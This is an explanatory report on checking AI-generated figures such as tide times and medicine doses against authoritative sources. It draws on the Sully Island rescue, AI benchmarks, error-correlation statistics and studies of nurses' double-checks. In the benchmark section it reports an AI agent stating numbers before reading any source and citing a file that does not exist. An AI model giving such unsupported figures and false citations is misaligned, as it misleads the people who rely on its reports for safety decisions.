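# Checking AI-generated figures against authoritative sources in safety-critical planning

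## What is an AI-generated figure, and in what ways can it be wrong?

Checking an AI-generated figure means finding out, before anyone acts on it, whether it is correct and fits the case at hand. A figure is any number, time, date, dose or measurement on which a plan depends, such as the hour of low tide, the millilitres of a medicine or the weight a rope will hold. It is AI-generated if it comes from an AI model, which here means a large language model, the kind of system that produces text and numbers in reply to requests in chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most such figures have a source of record, the body or document officially responsible for them. For tides it is a hydrographic office, and for a drug dose it is the approved label.

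People who ask a chatbot for a figure skip the authoritative source. In October 2025, two people asked ChatGPT for the time of low tide before walking out to Sully Island, off the coast of South Wales. A natural causeway joins the island to the mainland for a few hours around low tide. Tangermann's *Two People Almost Drown After Asking ChatGPT When Low Tide Was* reports that ChatGPT put low tide at 9:30 am. The two crossed in the dark and, according to Scoop Upworthy's *ChatGPT told hikers to cross the river at high tide*, started back at about ten on the morning of 14 October, when the tide was rising. Gordon Hadfield, who owns a restaurant on the shore, saw them enter the water and shouted through a megaphone for them to turn back.

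ChatGPT's time for low tide was wrong by roughly an hour and a half or more. The British Mountaineering Council's page for climbers, *Sully Island*, puts the usual crossing window at two to two and a half hours either side of low water. If low tide had been at 9:30, the causeway would have stayed open until at least 11:30. The sea was already over it at about ten, so low tide must have come at about eight or earlier. An error of that size is dangerous at Sully, where the tidal range is roughly 50 feet and the tide can come in over the causeway at up to eight miles an hour, as Tangermann notes. People who miss the window may be stuck for up to six hours, and the lifeboat charity RNLI's notice, *Eight people rescued from Sully Island in five days*, warns that some then try to swim.

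Neither account of the rescue records where ChatGPT got 9:30 from. It could have been the correct tide time for another day or port, or it could have matched no tide.

### How an AI model arrives at a figure

An AI model can recall a number from its training, read it from a page or table, or compute it.

Recall is the least dependable of these for anything local or changeable. Training adjusts billions of internal settings (the model's parameters) until the model predicts its training text well, but it doesn't give the model a list of facts to consult. The model tends to reproduce a number accurately if it appeared often in that text, as the boiling point of water does. The time of low water at one Welsh causeway on one October morning appears almost nowhere, and it is different the next day, so a model that answers from memory can only produce something that looks like a tide time. Recall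 can also produce outdated values. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and found that the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed.

Web search should let a model read an answer instead of recalling it, but only if the model searches. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, gave ten models of early 2026 a search tool and 4,097 multiple-choice questions on topics such as fees, deadlines and eligibility, drawn from government web pages in Canada, the United States and Australia. Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V3.2 on nearly all of them. The researchers then repeated every question a model had got wrong, this time giving it the right page. On average, in 34.5% of the failures the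 model had never searched but could answer correctly from the page. In another 37.6% it had searched and not found the page. In most of the remaining failures, the right page was among the search results and the answer was still wrong. Average accuracy also fell from 65.6% on federal questions to 56.7% on municipal ones, although most of the models searched far more often for the municipal ones. The questions did not cover tide times, which are also very local.

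Even with the right page open, a model can make clerical mistakes. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these into wrong citations, where the model takes a value from the wrong cell or mixes up two columns, and omissions, where it skips a row that the answer needs. All the models tested made both kinds of mistake. On one standard set of table questions, the error rate ranged from 5.7% of responses for the best model to 46.5% for the worst. Explicitly telling one model, Qwen3-8B, not to omit, miscite or invent anything lowered its rate only from 14.0% to 12.5%. The models tested were small and far weaker than the leading ones, so these rates do not apply to the leading models.

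The kinds of mistake AI models make with financial records also carry over to safety-critical planning. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, meaning AI models that work through a task on their own with software tools, in October 2026. Each agent had to answer 70 questions from 1,435 scanned volumes of US Treasury accounts, with web search switched off, and each answer was a single number. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, got 64.8% of its attempts right. About three quarters of all failed attempts ended in a wrong number rather than no number, and more than a quarter of those wrong numbers differed from the right one in a single digit. In one table from 1945, the correct entry is $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 before the last comma is faint. Eleven of 30 attempts returned the correct figure and sixteen returned $6,679,296,407.45, although the table's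 totals show which digit is right. Misread digits made 7% of answers from clear scans wrong, and 56% of answers from very blurry ones. The error rate for a phone photograph of a medicine label or a creased tide table is presumably between the two.

A model can compute in text or with a tool. In text, it writes out its working and predicts each digit of the result much as it would predict the next word, so a long column of numbers gives it many chances to make a mistake. With a tool, it writes a short program or calls a calculator, and the arithmetic is exact, but the inputs may still be wrong. The agents that Tambi and colleagues tested could all use the programming language Python. One question was about how much a group of State Department appropriations had changed from 1923 to 1924. The correct answer is a fall of $26,840.92, but seven of 30 attempts reported a rise of $63,159.08 because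 their total for 1923 was $90,000 too low. On another question, the printed subtotal for 1979 was itself a misprint, as the rows above it showed. Eight attempts divided by that subtotal and got a slightly wrong percentage.

Many figures come from more than one of these routes. For a child's dose, a model may recall the amount per kilogram, read the weight from the parent's message and multiply the two. The reply does not reliably show which route each part came from. In 36 attempts on the Treasury questions, Grok 4.7 gave a number before it had read any page, and in about half of its failures the figures in the reply did not appear in anything it had read. One reply cited a file that does not exist. A citation beside a number is therefore weak evidence that the number came from the cited source.

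### Six kinds of error

Identifying exactly where a figure went wrong is useful because a check that catches one kind of error can miss another. For example, the label of an imaginary medicine gives a daily dose of 20 mg per kilogram of body weight, split into two equal doses, and the syrup contains 40 mg per millilitre. A child who weighs 18 kg needs 360 mg a day, so each dose is 180 mg, or 4.5 mL.

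| Kind of error | What has gone wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | A fact about this particular case is false | The parent gives last year's weight, 15 kg, and the dose comes out at 150 mg |
| Wrong reference value | A general value differs from the one in the source of record | The model uses 30 mg per kilogram a day, and the dose comes out at 270 mg |
| Wrong formula | The values are right but the method of combining them is not | The model forgets to halve the daily amount and gives 360 mg as one dose |
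| Wrong arithmetic or unit | The method is right but a sum or a unit slips | The model takes 40 pounds for 40 kilograms, and the dose comes out at 400 mg |
| Poor applicability | The figure is correct for some other person, place, time or purpose | The child has kidney disease, for which the label sets a lower dose than 180 mg |
| Omission | The plan needs a figure or warning that the model did not supply | The reply gives 4.5 mL and leaves out the label's limit of five days |

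A wrong input, reference value, formula or sum usually produces a false number, which can be checked against the true one. Poor applicability is harder to see because the number is correct, but for a different situation. Full Fact found this problem when it asked about rules that differ among the four nations of the United Kingdom, and several models gave one nation's rules as if they applied to all four. ChatGPT's 9:30 low tide may be another example. If 9:30 was the real low tide at another port, the error was poor applicability. Otherwise it was a wrong reference value, and the two people in the water could not have told which.

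An omission leaves the reader no number to doubt. Tangermann also describes two hikers near Vancouver who had to call a rescue team in the spring of 2025 after reportedly planning their outing with ChatGPT. They wore flat-soled sneakers, unaware that there would still be snow at altitude. A plan that omits the snow would fail even if every distance and walking time in it were accurate. Bro Radio's *Sully Island visitors caught out by high tide* reported a second rescue at Sully Island, where the problem was the height of the tide rather than its time.

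One answer can contain several errors, and sometimes the result is correct despite an error. In tests by Yang and colleagues, when Qwen3-8B misread or skipped part of a table, its final answer was still right 47% of the time. A correct result therefore does not prove that the working was sound, and the same working may fail on the next question.

### How reliable current models are

The best models are now very accurate on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions that people find simple and that at least one model had got wrong in a trial. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in families of four close variants, and a model passed a family only if it was consistently right across the variants and on repeated tries. On that measure the same five models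 averaged 85.8%. Each could solve every family at least some of the time, so the failures came from inconsistency. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped there much less than it did with text, which matters to anyone who photographs a label and asks a model what it says.

Models are somewhat less accurate on specialised questions. On *AusClinBench* (2026), which covers current Australian clinical policy, the best of 28 models, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 92.7% of 137 questions correctly. It declined to answer one question and got nine wrong, so a user would have had a warning for one of its ten failures. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined a fifth of the questions and still gave wrong answers to a quarter of the full set.

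Results are lower again when the model has to find an official figure itself. The best model tested by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.3% with web search. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of the same questions. Newer models would probably do better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tambi and colleagues tested models from the autumn of 2026 and got a best result of 64.8%, but on harder material, which they chose partly because the tables contained a way to confirm the answer. Such tables tend to have faint and awkward figures, so the score is too low to use as a forecast for a clean web page.

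These percentages are averages over questions of very different difficulty, so they don't give the probability that one particular figure is right. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 51% of its attempts at the Treasury questions overall, but 73% on clear scans and 25% on very blurry ones. Someone with a single question often cannot tell which rate applies. The averages also don't show whether an agent fails occasionally on many questions or consistently on the same ones. The Treasury agents usually solved a given question on all three attempts or on none, and in 72 combinations of agent and question the agent returned the same wrong number every time. In those cases the agent had almost no chance of being right, whatever its overall score. The percentages also don't measure the size of the mistakes, so a low tide time that is wrong by five minutes counts the same as one that is wrong by an hour and a half.

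A plan rarely depends on just one figure. If each figure had a 97% chance of being right, and errors were independent, a plan with ten figures would have about a 74% chance of containing no errors, and a plan with twenty about 54%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true proportions will differ, but more figures still mean a greater chance of error. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026) shows this effect in AI models that searched the Korean web to fill in whole tables. Claude Opus 4.7 assembled an essentially correct list of rows in 82% of 228 tasks, but most of those tables had at least one wrong cell. It completed only 16% of the tables without an error, and no other system did better.

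## What makes a check worth making?

The value of a check depends on how many wrong figures it leaves in a plan. Pfeiffer (2020), writing about medication safety, defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. For an AI-generated figure, one source is the model's reply, and the other may be an official table, a recalculation or a second person. The figure goes into the plan if the two agree; otherwise someone has to find out which is right.

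### Errors caught, errors missed and false alarms

In a hypothetical example, an AI model supplies 1,000 figures, 100 of which are wrong. A check flags 90% of the wrong figures. It also flags 5% of the right ones, because the person checking sometimes opens the wrong page or makes an arithmetic error.

| | Wrong figures | Right figures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
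| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Two thirds of the flagged figures are wrong. Of the 865 that pass, 10 (about 1.2%) are wrong, compared with 10% before the check.

For a whole plan the gain is larger. Without the check, each figure has a 90% chance of being right, so a plan with 20 figures has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of having no errors. If someone correctly resolves all 135 flagged figures, only 10 of the 1,000 figures are still wrong, and the plan's chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A check that caught only half of the errors would raise it to 36%, and one that caught 99% would raise it to 98%.

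Settling the flagged figures correctly matters as much as flagging them. If the person settles on a wrong value for one flagged figure in five, 27 of the 135 end up wrong, 37 wrong figures remain in all, and the plan is entirely correct only about 47% of the time. Choosing between two conflicting numbers takes a third piece of evidence unless one of them came from the source of record. Averaging them doesn't help. If one website lists low tide at 8:00 and another at 9:30, the average, 8:45, is probably wrong too.

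False alarms become more of a problem as AI models improve. If only 10 of the 1,000 figures were wrong, the same check would flag nine of them along with about 50 correct ones, so roughly six flags in seven would be false. Someone who has looked into several false alarms in a row may dismiss a real one. A suitable tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement, prevents trivial alarms, such as one over two tide times that differ by a minute, but a tolerance that is too wide lets real errors pass.

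The percentages for whole plans also assume that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong figure in a plan doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. In practice, one wrong body weight can make every dose in a plan wrong. If the 1,000 figures belong to 50 plans of 20 figures each and the ten remaining errors fall at random, about 41 plans are free of errors. If all ten errors fall in one plan, the other 49 are free of errors, but anyone who follows that plan has ten wrong figures.

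Repeating the same check may not catch the last ten errors, because the check may be unable to detect them. Only one error would remain if the second pass also caught 90%, but it could miss all ten. For example, comparing a dose with the adult dose on a label will confirm an adult dose every time, even if the patient is a child.

### When the check repeats the mistake

In the earlier syrup example, a child who weighs 18 kg needs 180 mg per dose. If the parent types last year's weight, 15 kg, into a chatbot and then into a dose calculator, both return 150 mg. The two answers agree, so nothing alerts the parent. This is a shared error, meaning that the original and the check contain the same mistake. An independent check makes shared errors less likely because whoever does it has not seen the first answer and doesn't reuse its inputs or method.

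Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard result from statistics to work out how often two sources are wrong together. If the AI model is wrong with probability p₁, the check is wrong with probability p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁·p₂ + r·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The correlation r is 0 if the check is equally likely to be wrong whether the model is right or wrong. It rises as the check and the model are wrong about the same figures more often. The first term, p₁·p₂, is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

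The formula follows from scoring each source 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the probability of a joint error. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, p₁·p₂, plus the covariance. The covariance is r times the product of the two standard deviations, and a score of 0 or 1 with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)).

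Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two sources with error rates of 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both sources are wrong in 0.5% of cases. If the errors overlap as much as possible, both are wrong in 5% of cases, ten times as often. The table below uses 10% for the AI model and 5% for the check. It also includes a correlation of 0.3, which is realistic for two AI models, since the researchers measured an average of about 0.25 between models' text answers.

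| Correlation r | Both wrong | Out of 1,000 figures | Share of the model's errors that the check also gets wrong | Chance that a 20-figure plan has no joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5 | 5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25 | 25% | 61% |
| 0.69 (maximum) | 5% | 50 | 50% | 36% |

The overlap cannot exceed 5%, because the check is wrong on only 5% of the figures. At that overlap the correlation reaches its maximum of 0.69, because the model still makes errors that the check does not. The last column again assumes that errors are independent across figures.

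The rate at which the model and the check are both wrong is an upper limit on the rate of unnoticed errors. Gorbett and colleagues studied true-or-false claims, where two wrong verdicts on the same claim always match, but two wrong numbers can differ. If the model gives 270 mg because it used the wrong amount per kilogram, and a calculator gives 150 mg because the parent entered the wrong weight, the disagreement still shows that there is an error. The parent then has to realise that both doses may be wrong, because someone who assumes that one must be right will choose a wrong dose either way.

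Accuracy can make up for a lack of independence. If a check is wrong only 1% of the time, the check and the model will both be wrong at most 1% of the time, however correlated their errors are. If each is wrong 10% of the time, they will both be wrong as little as 1% of the time only if their errors are uncorrelated. An official tide table is therefore a better check than a second opinion whose main merit is its independence.

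### Why separate people make the same mistakes

Keeping people apart does not make their errors independent. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other. In 1984 the researchers ran every version on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

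Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right in more than 99% of cases. Yet in some cases eight versions failed at once. Even if every version had failed independently in 1% of cases, eight would have failed together only about once in five billion cases. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Knight and Leveson had suspected from the start that people tend to make mistakes at the same difficult points even when they work alone.

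The cause of an error affects whether a second person will catch it. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the American Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), separates errors that arise within one person, such as miscalculating a dose, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as misreading a badly designed label. A second person will rarely make the same miscalculation but can misread the same label.

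Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, apply similar reasoning to nuclear power plant operators. A momentary slip by an operator who understands the situation does not make the next error more likely, but an operator who misunderstands the situation will probably make another error. Changing the crew does not always help, because a whole organisation can share a mistaken belief. Strong enough new information can correct the misunderstanding. In their example, operators at first disbelieve an instrument that shows the coolant level falling, but have to reconsider when the pumps begin to fail and alarms sound. For the child's dose, the equivalent would be to weigh the child instead of typing 15 kg a second time.

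Nobody has good estimates of how much one person's error raises the chance that the next person will make one too. Nuclear safety analysts use equations from a 1983 handbook, which sort this dependence into levels. For a checker who is normally wrong 5% of the time, the equations give a chance of missing someone else's error of about 10% for low dependence, 19% for moderate and 53% for high. The 25% in the table above falls between moderate and high.

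Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that these levels never had a documented basis, although analysts have used them for over four decades. They made preliminary estimates from student operators on a simulated plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions were between 20% and 100%, compared with 50% for high dependence in the handbook. Each estimate rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. The list includes only pairs with at least one joint failure, which biases the estimates upwards.

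### Double-checking in hospitals

For decades, hospitals have had a second nurse verify the drug and dose before a patient receives certain medicines. The check is independent if the second nurse works from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's result, and primed if the second nurse already knows the answer to confirm. ISMP gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?"

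ISMP estimates that independent checks can cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%, based on some studies in which they caught 95% of errors. This is close to a best case, because those studies were of pharmacy work, and other studies that ISMP lists found that second checks caught 58%, 33% or 15% of errors. At 33%, an error rate of 10% would fall only to 6.7%. The 15% comes from a simulation in which nurses used a checklist to catch medicines meant for a different patient. They caught 80% when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identifying details.

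In practice, nurses seldom check independently. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital's policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses and explained step by step how to do it. Nurses checked 36 of these doses independently (1%) and made primed checks on 3,296 (92.5%). The rest had an incomplete check or none. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the researchers still found no clear benefit from double-checking, though their results don't rule out a modest one.

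The results were better where a second check was optional. Nurses chose to make one for 416 of 1,577 such doses. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with the check and 37 without. Only seven of these optional checks were independent, so primed checks may sometimes help. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure. The study was observational, so it cannot separate the effect of the check from the circumstances in which nurses chose to make it.

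English hospitals have similar trouble with independence. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 hospital trusts. All required double-checks for at least some medicines and 63% required them to be independent, but only 26% explained how to do this or why it mattered. The researchers also surveyed 48 medication safety officers. Only 4% said staff always followed the policy, and 33% said they followed it some of the time. One officer suspected that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?"

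Experiments give a better test of what a second person adds. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checks while they treated a simulated patient, and planted two errors. Double checking raised the share who noticed a vial of the wrong drug from 54% to 100%, and the share who noticed a wrong dose for the patient's weight from 9% to 33%. The nurses could find the wrong vial by comparing its label with the order, but the wrong dose was in the prescription itself, so they could find it only by questioning or recalculating the dose.

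The trial was too small to measure these effects precisely. The 9% and 33% are two of 22 pairs and seven of 21, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a very large benefit. The groups also gave different drugs, insulin in the double-check group and the sedative midazolam in the single-check group, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the rules require.

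The wider evidence is no stronger. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies and rated three as good. One was the trial by Douglass and colleagues, another was an observational study in Finland that linked double-checks with fewer errors, and the third measured only how often nurses made the checks. A large but weaker trial on three wards for older patients recorded 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checks and 3.0 without, but relied partly on staff to report their own errors. In a trial of insulin injections, the researchers counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-check group and from medical records in the other, which made double-checks look better than they were.

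Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that double-checks reduce errors, which is different from evidence that they don't. Only three of the 13 studies they reviewed reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* adds that six of the 13 did not test whether double-checks reduced errors.

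Studies outside hospitals also give little support for adding a second checker. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology, and found none in which two people detected errors better than one. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it, which fits the difference between catching a wrong vial and catching a wrong dose.

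In 2026, Westbrook's team published a randomised simulation comparing independent double-checks with single checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part. In each of 41 sessions, two nurses prepared and gave medicines under both conditions, in random order. The researchers had planted errors among the medicines. The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect an error. The last column below shows what two nurses would detect together if each missed errors at the single-check rate and their misses were independent.

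| Nurses | Single check | Independent double-check | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |

The experienced nurses did nearly as well as two independent checkers would be expected to. The early-career nurses gained nothing from a second person, and their drop from 73% to 67% could be due to chance. One cause of the shortfall is social loafing, the tendency to try less hard on a shared task. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The rules of the trial could stop the nurses from sharing answers, but each nurse still knew that a colleague would also check.

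The independent double-checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and Westbrook reports that the nurses overwhelmingly called them unworkable on busy wards. The trial also had no group that made primed checks, so it does not show how much better independent checks are than the kind nurses usually make.

A second checker can also review an error and miss it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses checked the incorrect step and did not notice the error.

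Some hospitals are now reconsidering double-checking. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 patients. Halligan (2025) describes a five-year research programme in England, begun in January 2025, that will develop a method for safe single-checking and test it in a trial.

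### From nurses to AI-generated figures

None of these studies involved a chatbot, but their findings about priming probably apply to anyone who has just read a chatbot's answer, because they concern the person who checks. A parent who has seen "4.5 mL" and then opens the label is likely to look for something that confirms it. Some English hospitals instruct the second person to finish the calculation before confirming the first person's answer. The parent can do the same by working out the dose from the label and writing it down before comparing it with the chatbot's. Checking particular details is also better than asking whether an answer seems right. For a tide time, these would be the port, the date and whether the table uses summer time.

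The detection rates do not apply to a walker checking a tide time. They come from trained nurses who used familiar equipment and looked for errors that researchers had chosen. The walker has less training but an easier task, because the official table already contains the answer.

The official table is also worth checking despite the disappointing results for double-checks. A second nurse can hear the first nurse's answer, defer to a senior colleague or rely on someone else to be careful, but the entry in a tide table is the same whatever the chatbot said. Although the reader can still open the wrong page or misread a column, that is a smaller risk than depending on a colleague's attention. Looking up the entry is also quicker than a nurse's double-check, which took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes in the Sydney study.

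A nurse who miscalculates a dose will probably get it right on a fresh attempt, but the AI agents that worked on the US Treasury accounts sometimes returned the same wrong number every time. A repeated answer from the same model is therefore weaker evidence than a repeated calculation by a person.

A new check helps most when it covers something that no existing check covers. ISMP describes how a hospital might review its chemotherapy checks and find that the prescriber, the computer system, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists all verify the patient's body surface area, but nobody verifies that the drug is due on that day of the treatment. Someone planning a walk to Sully Island could make the same mistake by looking up the time of low tide in three places and never checking its height.

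## How is a figure checked against an official source?

A reference check compares a figure with the value in its official source. It works best for figures that official documents state directly, such as tide times and daily dose limits. It can only partly check a figure that someone has to calculate. For example, a medicine label may give a dose of 20 mg per kilogram a day, but it will not list the dose for an 18 kg child.

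The procedure has six steps:

1. Name the source of record.
2. Go to it directly, without using the AI model's link or summary.
3. Write the official value down before rereading the model's answer.
4. Make sure that both figures describe the same quantity, place and date, and use the same clock, unit, baseline and edition.
5. Compare them, using a tolerance chosen beforehand.
6. Record the result.

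### Finding the official value

The UK Hydrographic Office is the source of record for tides around Britain. Its free EasyTide service covers more than 600 ports for the current day and the next six. Digital Watch's *AI can mislead on tides and outdoor safety*, written after the first Sully Island rescue, adds the Met Office for British weather. Some figures, such as the walking time between two villages, have no source of record, so a reference check cannot settle them.

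Going directly to the source means reading the leaflet in a medicine's box or typing in an address that the organisation has printed. A link in the model's reply may be as wrong as the figure. Inland Fireworks, an Australian company, asked ChatGPT how to apply for a review after a safety regulator seized $80,000 worth of its imported fireworks. According to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*, the company sent its application a day before the deadline, but the address ChatGPT had given it did not exist. The commissioner refused to accept the application late. A model can also misread an official page, so its summary is not a substitute for the page.

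Rereading the model's answer before looking at the official source primes the checker to expect the same figure. A person checking a painkiller dose would instead copy "two every six hours, at most six in 24 hours" from the packet before returning to the chat. It would be better still to read the packet before asking the model at all.

### Matching the two figures

If two figures measure different things, they can disagree when both are correct, or match when one is the wrong answer to the question. The US label for Tylenol Extra Strength (acetaminophen, also called paracetamol) gives two figures for a 24-hour period. The directions set a limit of six 500 mg caplets (3,000 mg) unless a doctor advises otherwise, while the liver warning applies above 4,000 mg. If a chatbot gives 4,000 mg as the most someone can take in a day, that person could find the same number on the label and wrongly treat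 the liver warning threshold as confirmation of the dose limit.

A medicine's maximum dose can also depend on what it is prescribed for. *Renoprotective vs. Antihypertensive Dosing of Renin–Angiotensin System Inhibitors in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Maciejczyk, Dworakowska and Bujalska-Zadrożny, 2026) compared the official documents for 282 medicines sold in Poland. The documents for lisinopril generally set a maximum of 20 mg a day for protecting the kidneys, but 40 to 80 mg a day for lowering blood pressure.

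Place and date are easier to match, but getting either wrong can cause a large error. The UK Hydrographic Office's *EasyTide FAQs* give rough times for high water at spring tides, the biggest tides of each fortnight: 7:00 in Plymouth, 13:30 in Greenock and 16:00 in London. At any one port, high water comes about 50 minutes later each day on average, so yesterday's time is too early by about that much. A beach where nobody has measured the tide has no predictions of its own, so a walker there has to use those for a nearby port and allow for the difference.

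Official tide tables don't all use the same time zone. The Port of Milford Haven prints its tide times in Greenwich Mean Time (GMT), while the Royal Navy's *Tide Tables* for Plymouth already include British Summer Time. EasyTide lets users choose GMT or GMT+1 but does not switch back automatically when summer time ends. In July, someone who adds an hour to the Plymouth times, or forgets to add one to the Milford Haven times, will be an hour out.

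A difference of exactly one hour suggests a clock error, which may be in the official figure. In March 2026, the developers of a tide app found that it listed one San Francisco high tide at 6:21 am, while the station page of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) listed it at 5:21. Tide Tracker's *NOAA tide station pages displaying incorrect times due to daylight savings issue* (2026) describes how they searched their own code for a mistake before asking NOAA. Staff there confirmed that the station pages were wrong because they had not adjusted for daylight saving. The app used NOAA's underlying data, which appeared to be correct.

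Units can create a false mismatch in the same way. The San Francisco tide was 5.0 feet high, which a metric table would list as 1.5 metres. With liquid medicines, the strength matters as well as the unit. The NHS's *Paracetamol for adults* lists the largest single dose as 20 mL of the weaker liquid (250 mg in 5 mL) or 10 mL of the stronger one (500 mg in 5 mL), both of which contain 1,000 mg. If a chatbot gives 20 mL as the dose, assuming the weaker liquid, and the bottle at home holds the stronger one, that dose contains 2,000 mg, twice the single-dose limit.

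The baseline is the point from which a measurement starts. British tide tables measure height from Chart Datum, a level the tide seldom falls below. Land maps use Ordnance Datum, the average sea level at Newlyn in Cornwall between 1915 and 1921. At Milford Haven, Chart Datum is 3.71 metres below Ordnance Datum, so a tide of 1.00 metre in the port's tables is 2.71 metres below zero on a land map.

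Kidney function tests, which doctors use to adjust doses, have a similar problem. *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* explains that laboratories mostly report the result scaled to a standard body size, but dosing needs the patient's absolute value. The standard is 1.73 square metres of body surface, so for someone with 1.5 square metres, a reported 60 mL per minute means an absolute value of 52. None of the Polish documents that Maciejczyk and colleagues read used the laboratories' usual measure to adjust a dose.

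The edition also has to match. The Pediatric Trials Network (2026) instructs users of Drugs@FDA, the database of drug labels approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to find the product, open its list of labels and pick the one with the most recent action date.

### Choosing a tolerance and recording the result

The checker should choose the tolerance before comparing the figures, because someone who has already seen a difference of 40 minutes may decide that it is close enough.

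Some differences are harmless, and the tolerance should allow for them. Some come from rounding. NOC Innovations' *Why are there differences between published tide table information?*, from the UK's National Oceanography Centre, gives the example of computed heights of 4.649 and 4.651 metres. Tables with one decimal place would print these as 4.6 and 4.7, turning a 2 mm difference into 10 cm. Other differences come from the choice of past observations and the method of calculation, and the UK Hydrographic Office says two sets of predictions can differ without either being wrong. In an undated comparison for *Yachting Monthly*, Mark Browse looked up the tides at Dover and Ramsgate for one day in eight almanacs, websites and apps. They differed by up to 28 minutes and 23 cm. Browse did not have the actual tides for that day, so the comparison does not show which source was most accurate.

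For tide times, the tolerance should be well below 60 minutes, or it will let every clock error through. How far below depends on what the person will be doing, because the sea does not rise at a steady rate. If the tide follows a smooth cosine curve with 745 minutes between one high water and the next, then *t* minutes after high water it has fallen by this share of its full range:

½ × (1 − cos(360° × *t* / 745))

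In the 15 minutes after high water, the tide falls by 0.4% of its range, or 2 cm if the range is 5 metres. (NOC Innovations gives 0.8% and 4 cm, apparently because the factor of one half was left out.) The formula gives the same rise after low water, so an error of 15 minutes hardly matters to someone looking at rock pools at dead low tide. Two hours later, the sea rises much faster. At Sully Island, on a day with a 50-foot range, it would then rise by more than 80 cm in 15 minutes. Anyone who plans to cross back that late needs a much tighter tolerance or an earlier crossing.

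For a limit, the tolerance should apply in one direction only. If the label allows six caplets in 24 hours, an answer of five is safe, but seven is too many, even though each differs from the label by one.

If the two figures agree within the tolerance, the official one should still go into the plan. If they don't, the ratio between them may reveal the cause. A ratio of 3.3 suggests a mix-up between feet and metres, 2.2 suggests one between pounds and kilograms, and exactly 2 may mean the figures are for different strengths of the same liquid. If the model's figure is wrong, the checker also has to redo anything the model based on it, such as the time to turn back.

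The record can be one line, such as this one for the San Francisco tide: "High water 12 March, NOAA station page 5:21 standard time, app 6:21 daylight time, same tide, looked up 11 March." If the trip moves to another day, the line shows which figure to look up again and where.

### Testing a citation

AI-generated figures often come with a citation, which can help a reader find the source of record. The reader should check that the document exists, that it contains the number, and that the number means the same thing there as in the model's output.

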